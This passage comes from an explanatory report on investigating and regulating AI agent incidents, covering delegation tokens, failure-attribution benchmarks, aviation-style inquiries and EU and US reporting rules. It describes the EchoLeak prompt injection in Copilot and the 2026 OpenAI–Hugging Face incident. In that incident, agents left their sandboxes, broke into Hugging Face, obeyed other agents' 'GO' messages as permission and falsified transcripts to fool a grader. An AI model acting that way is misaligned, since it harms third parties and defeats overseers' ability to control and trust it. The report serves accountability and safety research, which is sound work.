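Getting people like MJ Rathbun's owner to use identifiers is harder. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, note that a company running agents for its customers can easily attach identifiers, but that a user can avoid them by running an agent privately or combining systems from several companies. They suggest that cloud providers could watch for large deployments, but one agent writing a blog post would be too small to notice.

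Websites could instead ask agents for an identifier before granting access. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limiting how fast unidentified agents can make financial transactions, but not shutting them out of services. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that sites which also serve ordinary software would find it harder to require identifiers, and that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

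#### Signed permission

An identifier shows which agent acted, but not who allowed it to. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, would record this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Log in with Google":

1. The user logs in with an identity provider, a service that vouches for who she is.
2. She registers her agent there, so that it has an identity separate from hers.
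3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both identities. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to check whether she has revoked it.
4. A service that receives a request from the agent verifies the tokens before it acts.

Many agents instead log in as their users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation, and contrasts it with using a token that names both the user and the agent. If the PocketOS agent had needed such a token, Railway's software could have determined that the request came from an agent and that Crane had permitted it only to manage web domains. The token's expiry date and limits would have mattered more than the power to revoke it, because the agent acted within nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to revoke a token.

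Someone still has to write the agent's limits, and people give agents instructions in ordinary language, which software cannot enforce reliably. South and colleagues suggest having a model translate a request such as "work on this project, but stay out of the financial folders" into a list of permitted folders, which the user then checks. This is better than enforcing the request directly, though the user may well approve the list without reading it.

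Delegation is also hard to record when agents instruct other agents. Suppose the marketplace's agent asks a warehouse company's agent to cancel a shipment, and that agent passes the request to a courier's agent. *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard that would let every company in such a chain verify which person started it. Revoking permission is also complicated when several people have authorised the same agent. One scheme that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent line of permission remains valid.

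Records of authorisation are more developed for payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user authorises a transaction by signing a mandate tied to its contents. This would settle whether a customer had authorised her agent to buy a lamp, but it would not have helped the seller, because the customer cannot sign on the seller's behalf.

### Does a complete log identify the decisive step?

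Even when the records are complete, an investigator may have to read hundreds of steps. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can read them instead.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing a failure to an agent and a step. It contains 184 logs in which teams of agents failed to answer a question. For each log, the model being tested has to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts.

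Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. The best scores for models in 2025 were 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published results for several current models in October. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models on logs of a single agent's work from other sources. These are the best scores in each set, which did not always come from the same model:

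| Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short (about 9 steps) | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long (about 29 steps) | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Short scientific tasks | – | 63.2% |
| Long software tasks | – | 26.8% |

The best step score on the long Who&When logs was under 9% in 2025, so 39.3% is a large improvement, although it appears to be based on only 28 logs. Specialised methods can improve a model's results. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reached 50.0% for the step and 72.3% for the agent by first filtering out irrelevant parts of the log.

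Models may also have more information than appears in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models as the models read the short logs. One model named the right step at most 14% of the time, but the classifier found it 48% of the time. They did not test this on the largest models, whose internals are not public.

Even the better scores should be interpreted carefully, because a model can sometimes find the error without following the argument. In one set of logs that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined, the test's designers had planted errors in such a way that choosing the last step containing any written reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends comparing every method with simple rules such as "always choose the last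 step".

There may also be no single right answer. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some logs in a later version of Who&When have several acceptable answers. Choosing the earliest decisive error is a sensible convention for engineers, who want to know where a task first went wrong, but an earlier mistake is not necessarily more blameworthy. The definition also requires guessing what would have happened if the error had been corrected.

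A log of an agent's steps may not include the error that led to the incident. In the lamp refund, none of the agent's steps was a mistake, given the policy it had read. The decisive error was an employee's failure to replace the policy file in January, which is missing from a log that starts with the customer's message. A model asked to name the faulty step would probably name one anyway. Similarly, at PocketOS, the deletion command would be easy to find in a log, but Railway's earlier decision to keep the backups inside the volume would not.

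Automated attribution is therefore useful for suggesting where a person should start reading, but it is not currently accurate enough to serve as a finding against anyone.

### What the records cost

Thorough records create privacy and security risks. A refund agent's log contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that as agents take over more of people's affairs, information about an agent could amount to information about its user, which governments or companies might abuse. A complete log of tool calls may also contain working passwords, so a thief who stole PocketOS's log might have found the token in it. A harness can instead record a code that identifies the token without revealing it.

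Companies may also resist disclosure to protect trade secrets. A full trace can reveal instructions and checks that a vendor has spent months refining, and fraudsters could exploit the marketplace's refund rules if they learned them. But companies can also use secrecy as an excuse. A limited view of the record would often be enough, since the seller can learn which policy the marketplace applied to her without seeing the vendor's instructions.

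Staff also have reason to worry about record-keeping. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Shreya Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can change how people work and lead to surveillance and resistance. A log of how long a supervisor spent on each refund could protect her by showing that she had four seconds to decide, but her manager could also use it to discipline her for taking ten. If the marketplace wants honest records, it should decide in advance who may see them and for what purpose.

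Storage is a smaller problem, but it can become a large one if the log saves every input in full. The harness resends the earlier text at each step, so such a log grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds one page, a 100-step task produces 5,050 pages of saved input, of which only 100 are new. Saving only the new text avoids this, but the log must then also record when the harness dropped or shortened earlier material.

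Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. The seller may not notice the deduction for months, and some harms take longer to appear, but every extra month exposes more personal data. Legal duties to keep logs settle the question for some systems. For others, the marketplace could keep detailed logs briefly, keep a short record of each payment for longer, and preserve the full trace whenever someone complains. It should not rely on the model's developer for a copy, because in 2024 some providers were already offering business customers a service with no logging, and Google's version deleted its logs after 72 hours.

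When an agent is asked to explain what it did, the system that acted may also be the source of the explanation that justifies the act, as Shi and DiFranzo observe. A model can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason played any part in the action, as with the PocketOS agent's "confession". Reasoning logged before the action takes far more effort to collect, but it is better evidence because nobody had yet asked the agent to account for itself. It may still leave out what influenced the model.

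An agent's explanation can be a useful lead if an investigator can test it. Suppose the refund agent's explanation is that it paid because the returns window was 60 days. The investigator can check whether that figure was in the text the model received, then run the same model several times with the correct policy to see whether it still proposes the refund. Both checks require the marketplace to have kept the old policy file and recorded the model's version.

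## How is an incident involving an agent investigated?

Someone investigating the lamp refund may want to prevent another mistaken refund or to decide who owes the seller £80. The investigator needs the same marketplace logs in either case, but staff may answer questions differently. The employee who forgot to replace the policy file will probably speak more freely to someone who isn't looking for a culprit. Air accident investigators have organised their work around this difference for decades.

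### Why aviation separates causes from blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets common rules for air travel. Under Annex 13 to its founding convention, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still do that in separate proceedings. Annex 13 also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings outside the investigation.

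The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the death in Tempe, can recommend changes but cannot punish anyone. Federal law keeps its reports on probable cause out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can admit its investigators' factual reports.

These rules encourage people to admit mistakes. They also keep an inquiry going after it has found someone to blame. After finding that a pilot pulled the wrong lever, an investigator who wants to prevent the next crash has to ask why the two levers looked alike. At the marketplace, an investigator who had identified the forgetful employee would go on to ask why nobody checked the file, and why the harness let an agent rely on a holiday policy in February.

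The separation between investigating causes and assigning blame is imperfect. The Board's statement of probable cause in Tempe centred on Rafaela Vasquez, and many people probably read it as a verdict on her. A no-blame inquiry also gives victims nothing by itself, so it is fair to them only if a court or regulator can separately consider who was to blame.

### When a company investigates itself

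In the 1970s, Congress took the US National Transportation Safety Board out of the Department of Transportation, which contains the aviation regulator that the Board sometimes has to criticise. The Board still depends on the companies involved, because nobody understands an aircraft as well as its manufacturer. It therefore admits manufacturers and airlines as "parties", which supply engineers and data and can propose findings. But the Board's own staff lead the investigation and write the analysis, and the Board can compel people to hand over evidence.

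A company that investigates itself has the same expertise as an outside investigator and can usually start sooner. But it also chooses the period to examine, the records to keep, the staff to interview and the findings to publish. It can protect itself without lying by defining the inquiry to exclude its most awkward decisions.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, write that a developer may not use the best methods for finding an incident's causes, and has little incentive to share some of what it learns. But outsiders can rarely investigate an incident alone. Public incident databases rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which usually leave out the agent's logs.

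### A framework for finding causes

Ezell and his co-authors borrow from aviation, where investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to trace an accident from the final unsafe act back through supervision to the organisation. Their framework sorts the causes of an agent incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

**System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same wherever it works. The framework lists four kinds: the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (also called the harness). Even the developer can find these factors hard to identify. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause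 the problem.

**Contextual factors** are specific to the task the agent was doing. They include the task's definition, the agent's tools and the information it came across. For example, a request may be ambiguous, a tool may have more access than the task needs, or a web page may contain false statements.

**Cognitive errors** are the closest to the harm. The framework divides them by the function that failed, and illustrates them with an agent that adds a payment service to a website:

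- **Observation:** the agent overlooks a payment route that already exists in the code, and plans to build a duplicate.
- **Understanding:** it does not grasp what a subscription is, so it never writes the code to bill customers again.
- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details although a safer ready-made one is available.
- **Action execution:** it chooses a sound plan but leaves out the handling of errors when it writes the code.

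Ezell and colleagues use these categories to describe visible flaws in behaviour and to suggest what to check next. "Cognitive" doesn't imply that the agent has a mind like a person's. "Action execution" differs from "execution" as defined earlier. An agent that deletes the right file in the wrong way has made an action-execution error, while any deletion that takes effect is an execution, whether or not it was a mistake.

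The factors can overlap, and an investigator should expect to find several in one incident. Each needs different evidence:

| Factor | Evidence that helps to identify it |
|---|---|
| System | Documentation, records of changes between versions, the system prompt, and logs from each part of the harness |
| Contextual | The user's request, any emails or web pages the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
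| Cognitive | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

The model's reasoning and actions help investigators identify all three kinds of factor. Rerunning an incident also requires the same version of the model, the same settings and access to the system. Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report should identify the exact version of the model and its tools, and include logs with the sensitive parts removed. Under their proposal, developers and deployers would keep the complete records and provide them to investigators on request. For serious incidents, they would also let investigators work with the model itself, on the company's premises if necessary.

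#### A prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. EchoLeak was a weakness to prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. Researchers showed in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. They reported the weakness to Microsoft, which fixed it.

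Ezell and colleagues use public information to fill in as much of the framework as they can. The system factor was a harness that didn't detect the incoming malicious email or stop the confidential data from leaving. The contextual factor was the attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read.

The cognitive error is uncertain. The model may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, which would be an error of understanding, or it may have recognised the text as an outsider's command and obeyed it anyway, which would be an error of decision-making. Both errors would produce the same visible outcome, but they have different remedies. The developer might address the first by marking outside text more clearly, while the second requires training the model better in what to refuse.

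An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's output and its written reasoning, though the reasoning may be incomplete. They would also need Microsoft's records of its defences before and after the fix, to judge whether the fix dealt with the cause or only blocked one email.

The framework shows what each party could have changed, but not who should answer for the weakness. Microsoft controlled the harness, and a customer may have been able to limit which documents Copilot could reach.

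### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a harder test of these methods, because of its size and because OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, led the main inquiry. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in isolated test environments with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Agents left those environments, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

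Hugging Face published its account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 26 August OpenAI released a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, three outside researchers published a study of the agents' behaviour. Two work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems.

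#### Warnings, intrusion and disclosure

The three accounts together give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave one another messages on an improvised message board, and some reach the internet. A team at OpenAI sees signs of both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
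| 4–6 July | Agents' activity knocks out an internal service. Staff discover that someone has gained administrator access to it, and rebuild it. This also happens to erase the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
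| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI, the company running the attacking agents. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned agents that were by then attacking its own infrastructure, not the attack on Hugging Face. Nine days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery of the link.

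Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. An "agent" here is one run of a model on one task, so these were not 700 independent parties. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Most of the rest, and perhaps all, were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that ran here with reduced safeguards.

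#### Who held which evidence

Hugging Face could reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events on its own systems, but could not identify the model or its owner. When staff tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on its own computers. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

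Outsiders knew even less. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (OECD, 2026), a 20 July entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, names no developer in its summary.

OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, their messages and its own alerts, but had not connected them to the intrusion. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already done so; OpenAI says this was true of two of the credentials. Hugging Face then told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

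Neither company's records were enough on their own to explain the incident. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI's tests, but it would still have needed OpenAI's transcripts to learn why the agents had attacked. An owner who wanted to stay hidden could have withheld them. Hugging Face was in much the same position as Scott Shambaugh after MJ Rathbun's blog post, but on a far larger scale.

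#### What the outside researchers could examine

OpenAI and the outside team agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under study as 7 to 13 July. The researchers say OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later.

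The longer period includes the alert of 27 June and the outage of early July, but all seven questions are about the agents and the test. The outside researchers and OpenAI agreed to leave out everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well it investigated, so OpenAI was left to examine its own conduct.

Even within those limits, three people had a great deal to read in six days at OpenAI's offices, four more than originally planned. During the first visit, they received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later tested how complete this set was by taking a random sample of messages and looking for the agents that had written them, and found that most of the agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

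OpenAI then invited the team back for a third visit and supplied a much fuller set of transcripts, selected by a simpler search. This brought the total to about 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI deserves credit for this, since it could have published after the first visit.

The researchers learned only on their third visit, with fuller data, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, so that a transcript showed one command when a different one had run. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning suggests that the falsifications were meant to deceive the automated grader, not human investigators. The researchers could not rule out more skilful falsification, which would be harder to find.

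OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. They describe these transcripts as the real record, not a copy the agents could edit. Both statements may be true if they refer to different logs. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not ask about the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters to anyone who wants to use an agent's log as evidence, and it came to light only because people outside OpenAI had examined the transcripts.

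#### An involved model as the analyst

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so people could not read them all. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access for this work, and they took no payment.

The team reported that the model once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and another time invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, partly because other agents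 on the message board had approved the submission. The team saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they were not confident that they could tell.

The investigators could not have examined this much material in the time available without AI, but they might have reduced the conflict of interest by having an unrelated model recheck a sample. Hugging Face had shown that an open model running on private computers could analyse an attack without sending the data elsewhere.

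The team had no access to the research model that drove the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the team from rerunning the incident with changes such as a solvable task or an empty message board. The team therefore had to rely on what the agents wrote at the time to explain why they acted as they did.

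#### How independent was it?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside team's report. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting the report and negotiating the redactions, though they stand by its conclusions.

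One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* at the online forum LessWrong, went too far in arguing that a report subject to such control is not independent in any sense. The researchers chose their own methods, interviewed OpenAI staff, and published findings unwelcome to the company, including the falsified transcripts. But the comparison with aviation supports part of the complaint, because the NTSB does not need an airline's permission to return for more data, and an airline cannot delete passages from the Board's analysis.

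According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. A company that does this voluntarily can decide how much an investigator sees. A regulator's reporting rules determine whether it can require more.

### Who proposed, judged and executed?

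It would be easy to summarise the incident as "the AI decided to attack Hugging Face". The earlier definitions separate the agents' choices from the decisions of people who had authority over them:

| Proposal | Who judged it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June | On-call staff, who advised that it need not stop | The run continued until the outage |
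| Resume security tests on 7 July | OpenAI, which approved the restart | Tens of thousands of agents began work |
| Use leaked credentials to enter Hugging Face accounts | Nobody at OpenAI; Hugging Face's software accepted the credentials | Agents gained access to the accounts |
| Run commands on Hugging Face's servers | Nobody with authority | Agents ran code on 41 parts of its production system |
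| Email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access | Nobody with authority; another agent objected | The agent that suggested it dropped the idea |

The restart on 7 July resembles the £100 refund rule. It was a judgment about running the tests, and it gave the agents standing permission to work inside their test environments, but not on anyone else's computers. The agents often acknowledged this limit in their reasoning. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", meaning the practice system it had been told to attack.

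Agents nevertheless behaved as if they could authorise one another. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because its task did not cover them. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, noting that "GO authorization" had arrived. The "GO" message was not a judgment, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the second agent power to permit the action. The objection to the email was not a judgment either, for the same reason, although it may have spared someone an unwanted message.

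If an investigator recorded the "GO" as an approval, the attack would look better supervised than it was. One copy of GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar mistake when it counted the message board's approval in an agent's favour.

### What the framework explains

The findings also fit fairly well into the categories that Ezell and colleagues propose:

| Factor | Findings from the reports |
|---|---|
| System | Training had sometimes rewarded cheating and the probing of systems. The model was unusually persistent. Safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products were off |
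| Contextual | Some tasks were probably impossible. Agents shared an internal service, found leaked credentials and read one another's messages |
| Observation | Little sign of error, since agents often noted that Hugging Face was outside their task |
| Understanding | Agents misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them, and some mistook other agents' messages for permission |
| Decision-making | Agents continued although their reasoning recognised that the attack was out of bounds |
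| Action execution | Some agents crashed their own runs, but such slips did not cause the break-in |

The impossible tasks were an important trigger. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had no legitimate way to succeed and no training in when to stop kept looking for other ways.

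The agents were also wrong about how they would be graded. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They did not simply submit these answers, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained each one. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check this. Wijk and colleagues found that about 60% of a sample of agents joined the attack mainly to learn about the grader, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or other agents' work. However, a model classified the motives, and these two were often hard to tell apart. The agents might never have attacked Hugging Face if they had known how OpenAI would grade them.

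The misunderstanding was therefore probably a cause, but it is hard to see how anyone could deserve blame for it. No one at OpenAI had a duty to tell the agents that cheating would work. Porter and colleagues' distinction between causal and moral responsibility suggests that a good list of causes is only a starting point for deciding who was at fault.

The framework's main categories describe the agent, its task and its surroundings, so they have no obvious place for an alert that on-call staff did not act on, or an observation that never reached the right manager. HFACS covers these in its levels for supervision and organisation. Restoring those levels would help an investigator work out who should answer for an agent's actions.

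### Which questions about responsibility remain?

OpenAI built the models, deployed them, ran the tests and set the tasks, so it was the developer, deployer, operator and user. Hugging Face was an affected third party, although flaws in its software, which it has since fixed, made the intrusion easier. The open questions are mostly about people inside OpenAI.

OpenAI accepts that it missed warnings. In its technical report, it writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day, it uses "should" instead of "could". "Could" is enough for a no-blame inquiry, which only needs to establish that an earlier response was possible. By writing "should", OpenAI admits that someone fell short of what others could reasonably expect, without specifying who.

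The report does not explain what the team that noticed the message board in late May did with the information. On 27 June, responders connected the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board. Yet OpenAI writes that when the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for the response were not aware of the board or the significance of the agents' communication. The report leaves unclear why these leaders lacked important information that others at the company already had.

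The on-call staff may not have been careless. Agents in ExploitGym are instructed to break into things, so an alert about hacking may have looked like the test working as intended. Whether the staff should have stopped the run depends on what they could see, what their instructions were and whether they had the power to stop it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run, which suggests the old rules were unclear.

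Responsibility for the missing safeguards is also unsettled. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. It is still unclear whether someone decided which work the monitor would cover or nobody had that job, which would be a different failure.

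The published accounts name no individuals, which suits an inquiry meant to prevent a repeat. In aviation, a court could then consider fault separately. For OpenAI, the possible forums include the US Federal Trade Commission, which has reportedly opened an investigation, and the law enforcement agencies that Hugging Face contacted. OpenAI also points to a safety committee of its foundation's board. That committee might be a forum in Bovens's sense if it can question managers and impose consequences, but the public cannot see what it asked or concluded.

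Any of these bodies could begin its investigation with the restart on 7 July, when a person last approved the tests before the attack. The published reports do not identify that person or establish whether they knew what the responders had found ten days earlier.

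## What do regulators require, and do their terms fit agents?

A regulator can demand more information about an incident than a company would volunteer, but only if the incident falls within the law it enforces. Whether it does depends on the law's definitions, and legislators wrote most of these with less active AI systems in mind.

### Who has duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the lamp refund, the software firm that built the agent is the provider of the system, the company that trained the model is the provider of the model, and the marketplace is the deployer.

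"Operator" is easy to misread because the Act and engineers use it differently. In the Act, it covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors, product manufacturers and providers' representatives. The marketplace is therefore an operator, but its support-systems team is not a separate one. The customer who typed the request has no role under the Act. A hobbyist who lets an agent run on its own in his spare time, as MJ Rathbun's owner may have done, isn't a deployer either.

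The Act does not define "AI agent". It defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Actions are not on that list, although "such as" leaves room for them. The law firm ECIJA, in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), reports that the Commission considers agents fully covered in its published answers to common questions. *EU AI Act FAQ* quotes the Commission as calling the existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents". This is surely the right reading, but a business can't tell from it which of an agent's steps matter under the Act.

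### When a deployer becomes a provider

The Act's strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The others serve purposes in areas the Act lists. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, these are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Neither the refund agent nor the coding agent at PocketOS seems to fall within these areas.

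A deployer can still end up with a provider's duties. Under Article 25 this happens if it does one of three things:

- it puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these matters most for agents. If a recruitment firm buys a general office agent and tells it, with a one-sentence instruction, to rank job applicants, the firm has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply information and help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

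The case is harder if the firm only asks the agent to "sort out the inbox" and the agent ranks the applicants on its own initiative. Nobody decided to change the system's purpose, yet it is now doing high-risk work. The Act defines purpose by what the provider intended, which suits a product with one job better than an agent that chooses its own intermediate steps. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a closed-door discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025, says that businesses further down the supply chain often lack the technical knowledge to tell whether their changes make them providers.

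Article 25 also applies to companies like Railway. A provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with whoever supplies the tools and services built into that system, covering the information and access the provider needs to comply. A July 2026 amendment allows fines for breaching these duties to cooperate and agree terms, but only once the duties take effect.

### Logs, oversight and a long delay

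A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life (Article 12), and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and tell the provider when something goes wrong.

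Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an action before it happens. A stop button would partly satisfy it, but would not help against a deletion that takes nine seconds. The Act requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could argue that a fast agent with destructive tools needs an approval step, though no regulator has tested that argument on an agent.

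The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed all these duties because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. Systems already on sale by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Vendors replace the models underlying their agents several times a year, so it will matter a great deal whether a new model counts as a significant change in an agent's design.

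The Omnibus also added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a list of codes for the bodies that certify products. It appears under "other emerging AI technologies", without a definition. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes them as influential but not strictly binding.

### Reporting a serious incident

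The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. Under *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The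 provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the causes. That last rule would have been useful at OpenAI, where staff happened to erase the agents' message board while rebuilding a service.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The duty therefore covers almost no systems at present.

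In draft guidance open for comment until 7 November 2025, the European Commission interprets the definition broadly. According to Hunton, a malfunction can include downtime, a sharp drop in accuracy or unexpected behaviour. Seghir and van den Broek note that an indirect link is enough, for example when an AI system's output nudges a person towards a harmful choice. But DLA Piper (2025) observes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined.

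Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and receives incident reports for the high-risk ones. It can enter premises, demand explanations from staff and order a company to preserve data. These powers are much closer to an air accident investigator's than to the terms on which outside researchers visited OpenAI.

### Rules for the makers of the most capable models

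A separate set of rules covers companies that train the most powerful models, regardless of how customers use those models. As of July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
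|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Developers of "frontier" models | Large developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Much the same as California's |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
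| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office | AI Office | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
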